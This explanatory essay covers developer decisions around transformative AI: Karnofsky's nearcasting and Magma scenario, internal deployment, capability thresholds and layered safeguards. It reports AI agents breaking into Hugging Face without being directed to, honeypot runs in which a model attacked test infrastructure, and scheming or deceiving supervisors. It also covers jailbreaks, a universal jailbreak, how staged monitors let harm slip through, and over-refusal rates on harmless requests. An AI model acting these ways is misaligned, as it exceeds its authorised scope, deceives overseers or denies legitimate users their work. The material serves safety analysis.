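# How developers should act once a transformative AI system is in use

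## What situation does the developer face?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A company that builds and deploys such a system has to decide who gets access to it, what to watch for, when to shut it off and whether to let it help design its successor. The company makes these decisions without knowing how safe the system is, while other companies work on their own systems.

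### Transformative AI

The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who set it out in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Because a comparison with two revolutions leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed version. A system meets it by passing any one of these tests:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
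- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as a very advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might be.

None of the tests requires consciousness or human-level ability in every area. A system that excelled at designing experiments could pass while lacking many abilities that people have. The term is therefore looser than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, and "superintelligence", a machine that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field.

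Readers tend to take Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI too lightly. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter it misunderstand it, partly because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". The industrial revolution is also a vague yardstick. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that even if AI outperformed people in many jobs, it would be far from obvious what counts as a comparable change. Timing is more awkward for a developer, because the definition depends on effects, and effects of that size may take years to appear. A company that waited for proof would get it after the important decisions had passed, so it has to judge by what the system can do.

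### Deployment inside and outside the company

Deployment means putting a model to real use. It is internal when only the developer's staff use the model, limited when selected customers do, and general when the public does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through the last two stages in the summer of 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company first offered a preview to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, then opened the model to everyone on July 9.

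Developers usually use a new AI system internally before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them, and that they may increasingly cut back external release to gain a competitive advantage.

A model that customers can't use is safer in some respects than a public one, because the developer knows its users and controls the machines. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it is safer overall. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Companies can also give internal systems powers that a customer's chatbot never gets, such as reading private code, launching training runs or calling on other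 AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could cause harm with such a system, deliberately or through badly written instructions. Outsiders see very little of this unless the company chooses to disclose it, because an internal system doesn't draw the user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage that a public product does.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists "privileged tasks" for internally deployed models, including generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining development infrastructure. A fault in this work can pass into whatever the company builds next.

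OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate risk, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

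### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that results when a person directs the system to a harmful end and it does what they ask. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, gives the example of a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. Nobody had given them that target. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model played a key role and that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. Tests like this one can take place before a model is deployed even internally.

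A developer needs to distinguish misuse from misaligned actions because they call for different safeguards (measures that limit what a model will do or for whom). Identity checks and trained refusals work on misuse because they can stop a person from getting a harmful result, but they do little when there is no malicious person to stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a document about the model GPT-6 Astra, treats the two as separate pathways to harm. For misaligned actions, OpenAI relies on training the model to stay within its authorised scope and, as a backup, on monitoring that can detect and stop what the model does. OpenAI notes that misaligned actions can cause harm during internal development as well as after release.

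### The deployment problem

The developer must decide when and how to deploy a powerful system while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to deploying theirs. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. He worked through it by nearcasting, which means assuming that transformative AI arrives soon in a world much like today's.

Testing reduces uncertainty about a model's safety but cannot remove it, because a deployed model will meet opportunities that testers did not think of. Penalising bad behaviour in training may also teach a model to avoid it only where someone would notice. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which a model facing very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while OpenAI recorded no attempts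 by Astra. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. It also did not guarantee that the next version would meet OpenAI's safety criteria. Exame reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain more time to meet them, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Rivals' progress is also hard to judge, because a developer can study their released models but must mostly guess about the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports these estimates along with Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. If Amodei is right about the gaps, a six-week delay is a significant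 concession to rivals.

The developer faces both action risk, the risk that its own system causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk, the risk that a less careful actor causes one if the developer holds back. Extra months of testing lower action risk but may raise inaction risk, so neither waiting nor releasing is a neutral choice. A model kept inside the company still carries action risk, and a system that is both powerful and safe could lower inaction risk by helping others defend themselves. People disagree about how much weight inaction risk deserves, partly because every company in the race can claim that its competitors are less careful.

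*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerous gap opening between the power of AI and human control of it. According to Exame's summary of the report, which Mills wrote for Axios, by November 2026 people at the two companies were debating whether to confine future models to the laboratories or halt the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had adopted either course as a general policy.

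### What changes once the system is in use

A developer that delays a system before anyone uses it loses mostly time and competitive position. Once people use the system, they arrange their work around it, and restrictions interrupt that work. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and jobs with no direct connection to cybersecurity. Such checks interrupt legitimate work when they sometimes err, but withdrawing the system entirely would interrupt every user's work at once.

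The developer also comes to depend on the system for revenue. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that the companies producing AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Much of the spending on data centres is based on demand that investors expect but have not yet seen. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, warned in its December 2026 outlook that AI firms "invest in, lend to, and buy from one another", as quoted in Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*. A developer that withdraws its main product therefore disappoints lenders and partners as well as customers. Its rivals can learn from the release what is possible and pick up any customers it turns away.

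Use at scale also exposes flaws that testing misses. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million conversations. Testers who run ten thousand conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but if the public holds ten million conversations a day, it will occur about ten times a day. Attackers add to the problem because they search for rare failures and can share them. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further safeguards stand behind the refusals, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't measure harm in practice. But because the model still fails to refuse some jailbreaks, OpenAI keeps a team on call around the clock to deal with new ones.

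A developer can still correct most of these flaws as long as the model runs on machines the developer controls. It loses that ability once the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are published or stolen. Anyone with a copy can then run the model without the developer's safeguards or retrain it to stop refusing requests, and no one can recall the copies. Mathur reports that Anthropic has responded to the danger of theft by building highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and that by late 2026 it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

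### Capability thresholds

Developers have tried to make some of their decisions in advance through written safety policies. The Carnegie Endowment describes the idea behind these policies as an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development if they are not. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

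OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework and first published it in December 2023, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* recalls. For hacking ability the framework includes a threshold named Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
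- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By September 1 it had confirmed the designation, its first. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that, when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. It had also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

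Thresholds of this kind are useful because they fix a response before commercial pressure peaks. But the company writes the definition, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. The thresholds also measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in although OpenAI had never placed it at Critical. That August, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach extending beyond its existing framework.

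### Are the systems of late 2026 transformative?

The best systems of late 2026 come close to parts of Karnofsky's definition in single fields, but their measured effect on the world falls well short of it. Astra's Critical designation means that a model can attack well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. The mathematician Levent Alpöge has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, made with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib say they have verified the proof, according to Exame. But Alpöge worked with the system, and Karnofsky's first test requires unaided research that leads to a world-changing technology. Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on jobs and small effects on overall productivity, although they finished most of their analysis in June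 2026 and think large, lasting productivity gains are likely. Fewer than 10% of people use generative AI daily for work, according to OECD figures cited in Common Dreams, and the forecasts collected in The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* put US growth in 2027 at an unremarkable 1.9% to 2.5%. Karnofsky's second test concerns what systems could do, so slow adoption may hide some relevant ability, but nobody has shown that they could take over most jobs. What developers did in 2025 and 2026 is therefore partial evidence about how to handle transformative AI, because their systems were dangerous only in some fields and they could still correct most mistakes. A practice that failed under those conditions is unlikely to work under harder ones, and one that worked may still fail with a more capable system.

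## How can its decisions be worked out in advance?

Karnofsky proposed nearcasting in 2022 as a way to plan for transformative AI without knowing when or how it will arrive. He took the name from nowcasting, such as FiveThirtyEight's election "Now-Cast", which estimated who would win if the vote took place that day. That is easier than predicting who will win months later.

Karnofsky wanted to get around the practical problem that advice about AI tends to reverse when assumptions about the future change. For example, helping a careful company move faster is useful if a careless one is about to overtake it, but harmful if the race itself is the main danger. Someone who thinks transformative AI may be decades away can't tell which case will apply. Specifying a date and circumstances makes the question answerable, but the answer holds only under those assumptions.

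### How a nearcast works

Karnofsky published no formal procedure, but his series of posts follows an order that others can repeat:

1. Fix the assumptions, such as how soon the system arrives, how its developer trains it and how far behind the nearest rival is.
2. Put a named actor in the situation, so that every piece of advice has someone to carry it out.
3. List the risks that this actor faces and the options it has.
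4. Derive priorities by asking which risks each option lowers and which it raises.
5. Vary the assumptions and see which priorities change.

Suppose a company could spend six more months testing a finished system. If its nearest rival is a year behind, the testing lowers action risk and adds little inaction risk, so the company should test. If the rival is two months behind, the rival could deploy first during those six months. The company then has to ask how careful the rival is, whether the two could agree to wait, and which tests it could have run earlier. The advice depends on the assumed size of the lead, and the fifth step is meant to find assumptions like that. Karnofsky left most of the fifth step to later work.

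Karnofsky gives three reasons for nearcasting, all of which he calls speculative. First, a nearcast is a starting point, because planners who know what to do in a familiar world can then ask how the real future will differ. Second, it focuses on the cases where preparation is most useful, because if transformative AI comes soon, the world will still resemble today's and people will have had little time to think. Third, planners who repeat the exercise can see how their conclusions change as the world does. Karnofsky expects to learn more from this repetition than from refining one plan for a system thirty years away, though he doubts that it amounts to even a good feedback loop.

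He also concedes that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most of the best human knowledge rests on observation and experiment, so a nearcast deserves far less trust than good natural science. He expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. He thinks the skill is to separate themes that would hold in many futures from details that nobody can foresee, much as one can predict decades of warming but not whether it will rain on a particular day next month. He trusts predictions about what a technology will be able to do more than predictions about how widely people will use it. This limit matters more for deployment decisions than for engineering questions, because deployment depends heavily on how people use a system.

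### The Magma scenario

Karnofsky's nearcast is about Magma, a fictional AI company borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year. They would train it using what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks, in which people approve or disapprove of the model's work on a broad range of tasks and training adjusts the model to get more approval. Nobody knows much about what happens inside the model.

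Under this way of training, a model that only looks good to its judges earns as much approval as one that is good. Magma therefore has to manage the danger of training a system that behaves well while people can still correct it but pursues some other goal once it finds a way to disempower them.

Magma can hold a system back for six to 24 months to make it safer, without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Karnofsky suggests that Magma may have this margin because it is well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. The rest of the world has changed little. AI has many commercial uses, but it has not fully automated science or pushed economic growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

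The other actor is IAIA, a hypothetical international AI agency that tracks projects close to transformative AI and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both intend to do what is good for humanity and actually do it, and that each believes this of the other. He calls this set-up relatively rosy and chose it to bring out as many useful strategies as possible. The scenario also places a world like today's one year away from transformative AI. He acknowledges that this implies a very sudden transition, and he considers it a key way reality is likely to differ.

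### The three phases

In the first phase, Magma does not yet have a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, and its main task is to get one. It should also protect its model weights from thieves and from a misaligned model that might exploit security holes. Karnofsky also suggests that Magma make deals with other companies to ease the race and produce what he calls public goods. These are findings that help every developer, such as demonstrations that a model will manipulate the people who supervise it. Meanwhile, IAIA monitors other projects and presses them to take the same care.

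Sharing such findings is risky because knowledge of how to make a system safe overlaps with knowledge of how to make it powerful. A vivid demonstration of a system's dangers also shows others what it can do. Karnofsky therefore recommends sharing more with cautious developers than with careless ones. He doesn't say who should decide which developers are cautious, and this is a serious gap because few companies will call themselves careless.

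The second phase begins when Magma can be confident that some of its systems are very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, while less careful actors might still deploy dangerous ones. Holding every system back then makes less sense, so Magma should use the safe ones, above all to protect the world from unsafe AI and to align the next generation. It should also keep making its systems more capable, so that safe AI stays ahead of unsafe AI, and make them harder to misuse, perhaps with limits that depend on who is asking.

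Karnofsky hopes for a cycle in which safe systems come out first, attract wide use and investment because people regard them as safe, and then help build safe successors. He thinks the cycle could fail if alignment methods stop working on more capable systems, if a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even against much larger defences, or if careless developers invest more and pull ahead. If it does fail, he thinks Magma and IAIA should pursue drastic measures, including government suppression of dangerous projects.

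The hardest choice he considers is whether Magma should deploy a system that might cause a catastrophe because others are about to deploy something worse. He treats this as a last resort that needs strong justification, since any actor may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

The third phase begins when there is very little risk of anyone in the world deploying misaligned AI. The main danger then comes from people and governments that use well-behaved systems to seize power. Karnofsky is much vaguer about this phase. He suggests that companies like Magma favour governments and other actors that are relatively positive forces, and that IAIA might broker a peaceful compromise if several powers compete for dominance.

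The passage from the first phase to the second matters most for a developer with a system in use, and Karnofsky expects the boundary to be fuzzy. He expects a series of alignment problems for systems of different capability, rather than a particular moment when someone "solves" alignment. He thinks a company can only make catastrophe as unlikely as possible for particular systems in particular uses. So a developer can be in the second phase with its current model and back in the first with the successor. It can also misjudge which phase it is in, and wide deployment, which is good advice in the second phase, could be disastrous in the first.

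### Magma's chances

Two researchers, Eli and Charlotte, extended the scenario and estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Eli's estimate was 25%, which Eli thought might end up between 10% and 50% after a few months of full-time thought. Charlotte's was 56%, with a range of 42% to 78% after the same amount of thought. The overall range of 10% to 78% combines these two ranges, so it mostly shows how much both estimates might still change.

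Eli added up the probabilities of four routes to success. He gave 10% to unforeseen conceptual insights and 5% to each of the others: a theory of how goal-directed systems work, a makeshift method that turns out to be enough, and tools that let Magma read a model's internals well enough to redirect its goals.

Charlotte first estimated a 10–60% chance that the system would follow its operators' intentions without months of extra alignment work. If it did not, she saw a 50% chance that Magma would have useful AI assistants to help with the repair. She put the chance of success at 50–90% with them and 10% without. The midpoints of her ranges give 0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.61, close to the 56% from her own model.

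Eli and Charlotte disagree partly about what kind of AI would be good enough. Eli was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI with values good enough for humanity to give it control of the future. Charlotte assumed, for simplicity, that an AI that follows its operators' intentions would be enough. Eli also expected attackers to have the advantage over defenders, which would make the protective work of the second phase less effective. Charlotte's estimate depends heavily on how AI behaves by default. The same formula gives 46% if that first chance is 10%, and 76% if it is 60%.

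Most of the spread therefore comes from facts about AI that Magma doesn't control. Eli and Charlotte also estimated how much it would matter if half of the talent working on AI risk disappeared. Eli's answer, which he calls very rough, implies that Magma's chance would fall from 25% to about 24.3%, and Charlotte's implies a fall from 56% to about 55.8%. Karnofsky is more hopeful about effort and thinks that taking the risk more seriously is likely to reduce it.

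Eli and Charlotte also dispute Karnofsky's claim that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could greatly lower its payoff, provided that training punishes hard-to-catch deception heavily. Suppose that undetected deception earns a model 1 point, detected deception loses it some larger number of points, and doing nothing earns 0. If supervisors catch half of all attempts, a penalty just above 1 point is enough to deter the model, but if they catch only 5%, the penalty has to exceed 19 points.

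But if the penalty is 19 and supervisors wrongly punish more than 5% of honest work, that work is no longer worthwhile for the model, and it learns to do very little. Supervisors who believe they catch half of all attempts at deception when they catch only 5% will set the penalty far too low. Imperfect checks can still deter deception, but only if supervisors rarely accuse an honest model and know what share of deception they miss.

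Karnofsky acknowledges that Magma might do best not to deploy its own system at all, and the same two researchers put more weight on this option. Luck plays a part in alignment, so the company that invests the most in it won't always have the safest system. In their toy model, a company that invests a third more than its rival still has a 30% chance of concluding, after testing, that it would be better to deploy the rival's system. They would like leading companies to agree in advance to deploy whichever system is most aligned.

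### Later plans

Karnofsky moved from a detailed scenario to a shorter list of useful work. His *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI projects that are successful and careful, and information security. He thought working on these was about as much of a plan as anyone needed for now.

In January 2025, Joshua Clymer published a similar plan, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*. That month, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued in *What's the short timeline plan?* that models had become so capable that acting without a clear plan was irresponsible. Hobbhahn (2025) considered Karnofsky's 2022 list insufficient for the stakes, but acknowledged that Karnofsky had not intended it as an extensive plan.

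Hobbhahn fixed harsher assumptions than Karnofsky had. AI can replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory by 2027, the company will accept a delay of three months at most, no major breakthrough in safety research arrives, and no major treaty changes the rules. With so little time, he reduced the plan to two minimum goals:

- The developer keeps its model weights and research secrets secure.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming successfully, which would mean pursuing hidden aims without anyone detecting or stopping it.

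If both hold, the developer can use that system to make its successor safe. Hobbhahn doesn't claim that his plan is consistent. He notes that a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay more for models whose reasoning people can read, although his plan relies on such models.

The choice of assumptions also determines which solutions a planner considers. A reply to *What's the short timeline plan?* points out that Hobbhahn's plan assumes that governments will stay out and that developers can rely mainly on technical tools. A planner who assumes that technical tools will fail in a race would instead plan for the US government to oversee development, curb the race and tighten security.

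Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, takes up the step that Karnofsky left for later and varies the assumptions. He arranges his plans by political will, which determines how much time there is for safety work:

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- Under Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment.
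- Under Plan D, the company has little interest, and a small internal team works with limited computing power and almost no lead.

Magma's six to 24 months overlap with both Plan B and Plan C. Karnofsky's scenario is generous because Magma gets that time without a government securing it.

*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, is a forecast in the form of a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates most of its research and makes progress ten times as fast. China steals one of its models, an arms race follows, and by the end of 2027 a misaligned superintelligence exists. In a summary that Manuel reproduces, the authors call the story a best guess based on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback. Unlike Karnofsky, who works out what a company ought to do, *AI 2027* predicts what developers will do, so it is more useful for seeing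 how a developer might behave under pressure than for deciding how it should.

The AI Futures Project turned to recommendations in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes a path to 2040 built on a joint US–China system for controlling AI chips. Companies keep training models, but both governments limit how capable the models can be and raise that limit over time. This Plan A is separate from Greenblatt's, although both depend on international cooperation. Its planners assume that the United States makes only good choices, but they require everyone else to behave realistically, including by trying to thwart the United States when that serves their interests. This is a harder test than Karnofsky's, in which both main actors are good. The plan also moves the biggest decisions from the company to governments, so it gives a developer less guidance about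 what to do if no such agreement exists.

### Objections to the method

One reader of Karnofsky's first post objected that the name "nearcasting" lends the method credibility that other fields have earned. People who nowcast elections or the weather soon find out whether they were right, while nobody can yet check a nearcast against the arrival of transformative AI. The reader suggested calling the method a form of scenario planning, which seems fairer. Ordinary forecasting is not an easy replacement, however. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. A nearcast is best read as an argument whose conclusions are only as reliable as its stated premises.

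The assumption of good actors causes more trouble in practice. Karnofsky notes that without trust, Magma would have to rely more on steps that don't need IAIA's cooperation. He says less about a developer that wrongly believes it is Magma. Such a company would welcome the advice to stay ahead, share information selectively and build increasingly capable systems.

Karnofsky also has a personal interest. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he was "not exactly a neutral party". His reasoning may still be right, but readers should check any conclusion that favours having a careful company in the lead by asking what happens if that company is less careful than it thinks.

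A detailed scenario can also mislead by leaving things out. Eli and Charlotte warned that any single story is unlikely to match reality and that people would take such stories too seriously. For example, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they are. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's prediction that the same world will have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

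A nearcast is open to the same mistake, because it starts from the assumption that the rest of the world doesn't change. Karnofsky partly avoids it in the second phase, where other people use Magma's systems to defend themselves. But he says little about rivals' customers, hospitals, banks or armies that have strengthened their defences with somebody else's AI before Magma deploys anything.

Errors of this kind are easier to correct when the planner writes the assumptions down. After a critic found mistakes in the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and a co-author promised to fix most of them and paid the critic $500. They still thought superhuman AI programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. Before the events happen, criticism can probably correct parts of such a model but not settle the larger dispute.

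### The assumptions in 2026

Karnofsky's scenario fits worst on the size of the lead. If Amodei is right that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, no single company has the lead of at least six months that Magma has. He estimates that Chinese models trail by six to twelve months, which would give the US companies as a group a lead within Magma's range, but only if they all waited together. The delays of 2026 were shorter. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI replaced the postponed GPT-6.1 Astra with a new version in November. Hobbhahn's three months therefore look like a better planning assumption than Karnofsky's two years.

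Karnofsky allowed that a company could get its margin from equally cautious competitors, but by July 2025 he had little faith in this. He told Wiblin that too many developers don't want to slow down, and that if Anthropic withdrew, most of them would welcome the better odds of winning. Anthropic and OpenAI both decided to postpone models, which is some evidence that caution can spread, but two companies can't create a safe margin while the others continue.

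The number of rivals also matters more than the scenario suggests. Karnofsky wrote about one company and one agency for simplicity, but expected there to be more actors. In 2025 Wiblin spoke of perhaps five top players, and *Introducing Plan A* lists the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, among the developers its rules should cover. If each of five developers independently had a 5% chance of deploying a catastrophically misaligned system, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would. The real chances are unknown and hardly independent, but the calculation shows why a careful leader can't end the second phase by itself.

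The training method has held up better. Hobbhahn expected developers to reach human-level research ability by training a large model on huge amounts of data and then improving it through reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen successful behaviour. This is still trial and error, and a model could still learn to earn the reward without doing what its developer wants. Much of the reward now comes from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, so human approval plays a smaller part than in Cotra's version. A more helpful change is that many models write out their reasoning before they act. Hobbhahn calls this lucky because supervisors can read the reasoning, though it helps only while the text reflects the model's real reasons for acting.

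IAIA does not exist. No international body tracks every leading AI project and has the standing to get a dangerous one shut down, and the joint regime in *Introducing Plan A* was still a proposal in July 2026. National governments do some of what IAIA would do. For example, the US government asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to selected partners first. In 2022, Karnofsky did not recommend pushing for a regulatory agency, but he thought work towards something like IAIA should arguably have started already. For now, advice that depends on IAIA can be followed only if governments or the companies themselves take it on.

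The sudden transition that Karnofsky doubted has not happened either. He contrasted the single dramatic choice he had described with a world in which a company decides for the twentieth time in a year whether to ship a slightly more capable and more dangerous system. OpenAI's run of releases and postponements in 2026 looks much more like that world. This pattern also makes the phases harder to tell apart, because a model can be both dangerous and useful for defence in one field and unremarkable in others. A developer therefore has to decide which phase it is in separately for each capability and each group of users.

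His advice on security still applies under all of these changes, and it matters more when the lead is shorter, because one theft can wipe out a three-month lead. Publishing evidence of danger also remains useful, particularly when several developers use similar methods and are likely to have the same failures. Building resistance to misuse remains useful too, since it requires neither a long lead nor an agency. Testing still applies but has to be planned earlier. A company that can delay for only a few weeks has to design its tests, and decide what results would stop a release, while the system is still in training.

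Advice that depends on spare time works less well. Karnofsky's second phase asks a developer to deploy its safe systems widely and keep extending their capabilities, relying on confidence built over six to 24 months. A company with a few months' lead would have to reach the same confidence much faster, and if it discovered a mistake after deployment, it would have little of its lead left to withdraw and repair the system.

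## Who should be given which capabilities?

A developer with little time to test a system can still limit the harm from its mistakes by giving some users more capabilities than others. For example, it can let everyone use the system to write ordinary software, but let only people it has vetted use it to build working cyberattacks. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

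Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 after rating its hacking ability Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports test results for several of the safeguards, though OpenAI ran most of the tests itself.

### Trained refusals

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. This behaviour is part of the model's weights, so it needs no extra software when the model runs. Refusals stop people who ask for something dangerous and give up when the model declines.

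Models sometimes refuse honest users whose requests look dangerous out of context. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's 1.1%.

Refusals fail when someone finds a jailbreak. OpenAI tested Astra on prompts that other AI models had written to get past the refusals of GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. This comparison favors Astra, because the attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat its predecessors. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

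A high refusal rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since similar prompts tend to fail together and a good attacker learns from failure. OpenAI therefore also uses a stricter test, in which the attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if none of a set number of attempts gets unsafe help. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

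### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or suspect. A prompt that gets past the main model's refusals may still fail to get past the classifier. OpenAI checks Astra's conversations for misuse in stages:

1. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity in a way that needs closer review.
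2. If it does, a slower model that reasons about the content compares Astra's response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high.
3. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers read the patterns of activity inside Astra while it writes. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text until a separate check blocks or releases it.

Checking conversations in stages saves computing power. Suppose the fast classifier uses 1 unit of computing power per conversation and sends 2% of conversations to a slow model that uses 100 units. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per conversation, compared with 100 for running the slow model on everything. However, the slow model doesn't check the harmful content that the classifier misses. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful content that reaches it, the two together catch only about 90%.

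OpenAI doesn't say how much these misuse classifiers cost to run. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for a separate monitor that looks for misaligned actions, but gives no figure for that either.

Refusals and classifiers work best together if they fail on different requests. If each independently misses 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both, but if both miss the same requests, 10% get through. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

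SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's own biology tests also found more refusals of harmless requests than with Sol, although its launch summary describes Astra as both safer and less prone to needless refusals, which may be true across all subjects combined.

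Even a low false-refusal rate affects many people, because honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose that one biology request in 1,000 is harmful and that SecureBio's rates hold in ordinary use. Out of 100,000 requests, Astra's safeguards would stop 83 of the 100 harmful ones, along with about 4,700 harmless ones. Sol's would stop 66 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Astra's safeguards would therefore stop 17 more harmful requests than Sol's, but also about 3,700 more harmless ones. The extra refusals are worthwhile if one of those 17 requests could help start an epidemic, but not if they would only have produced textbook material.

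Safeguards can also all fail at once. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that works across many prohibited requests. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

Astra's safeguards have held up better so far. Four private organisations looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, found new jailbreaks that produced help with building attacks. OpenAI then added protections against those jailbreaks. It expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind,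 so it tries to make finding them take a lot of resources. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised chip) just to run the model under test.

### Accounts, identity and usage limits

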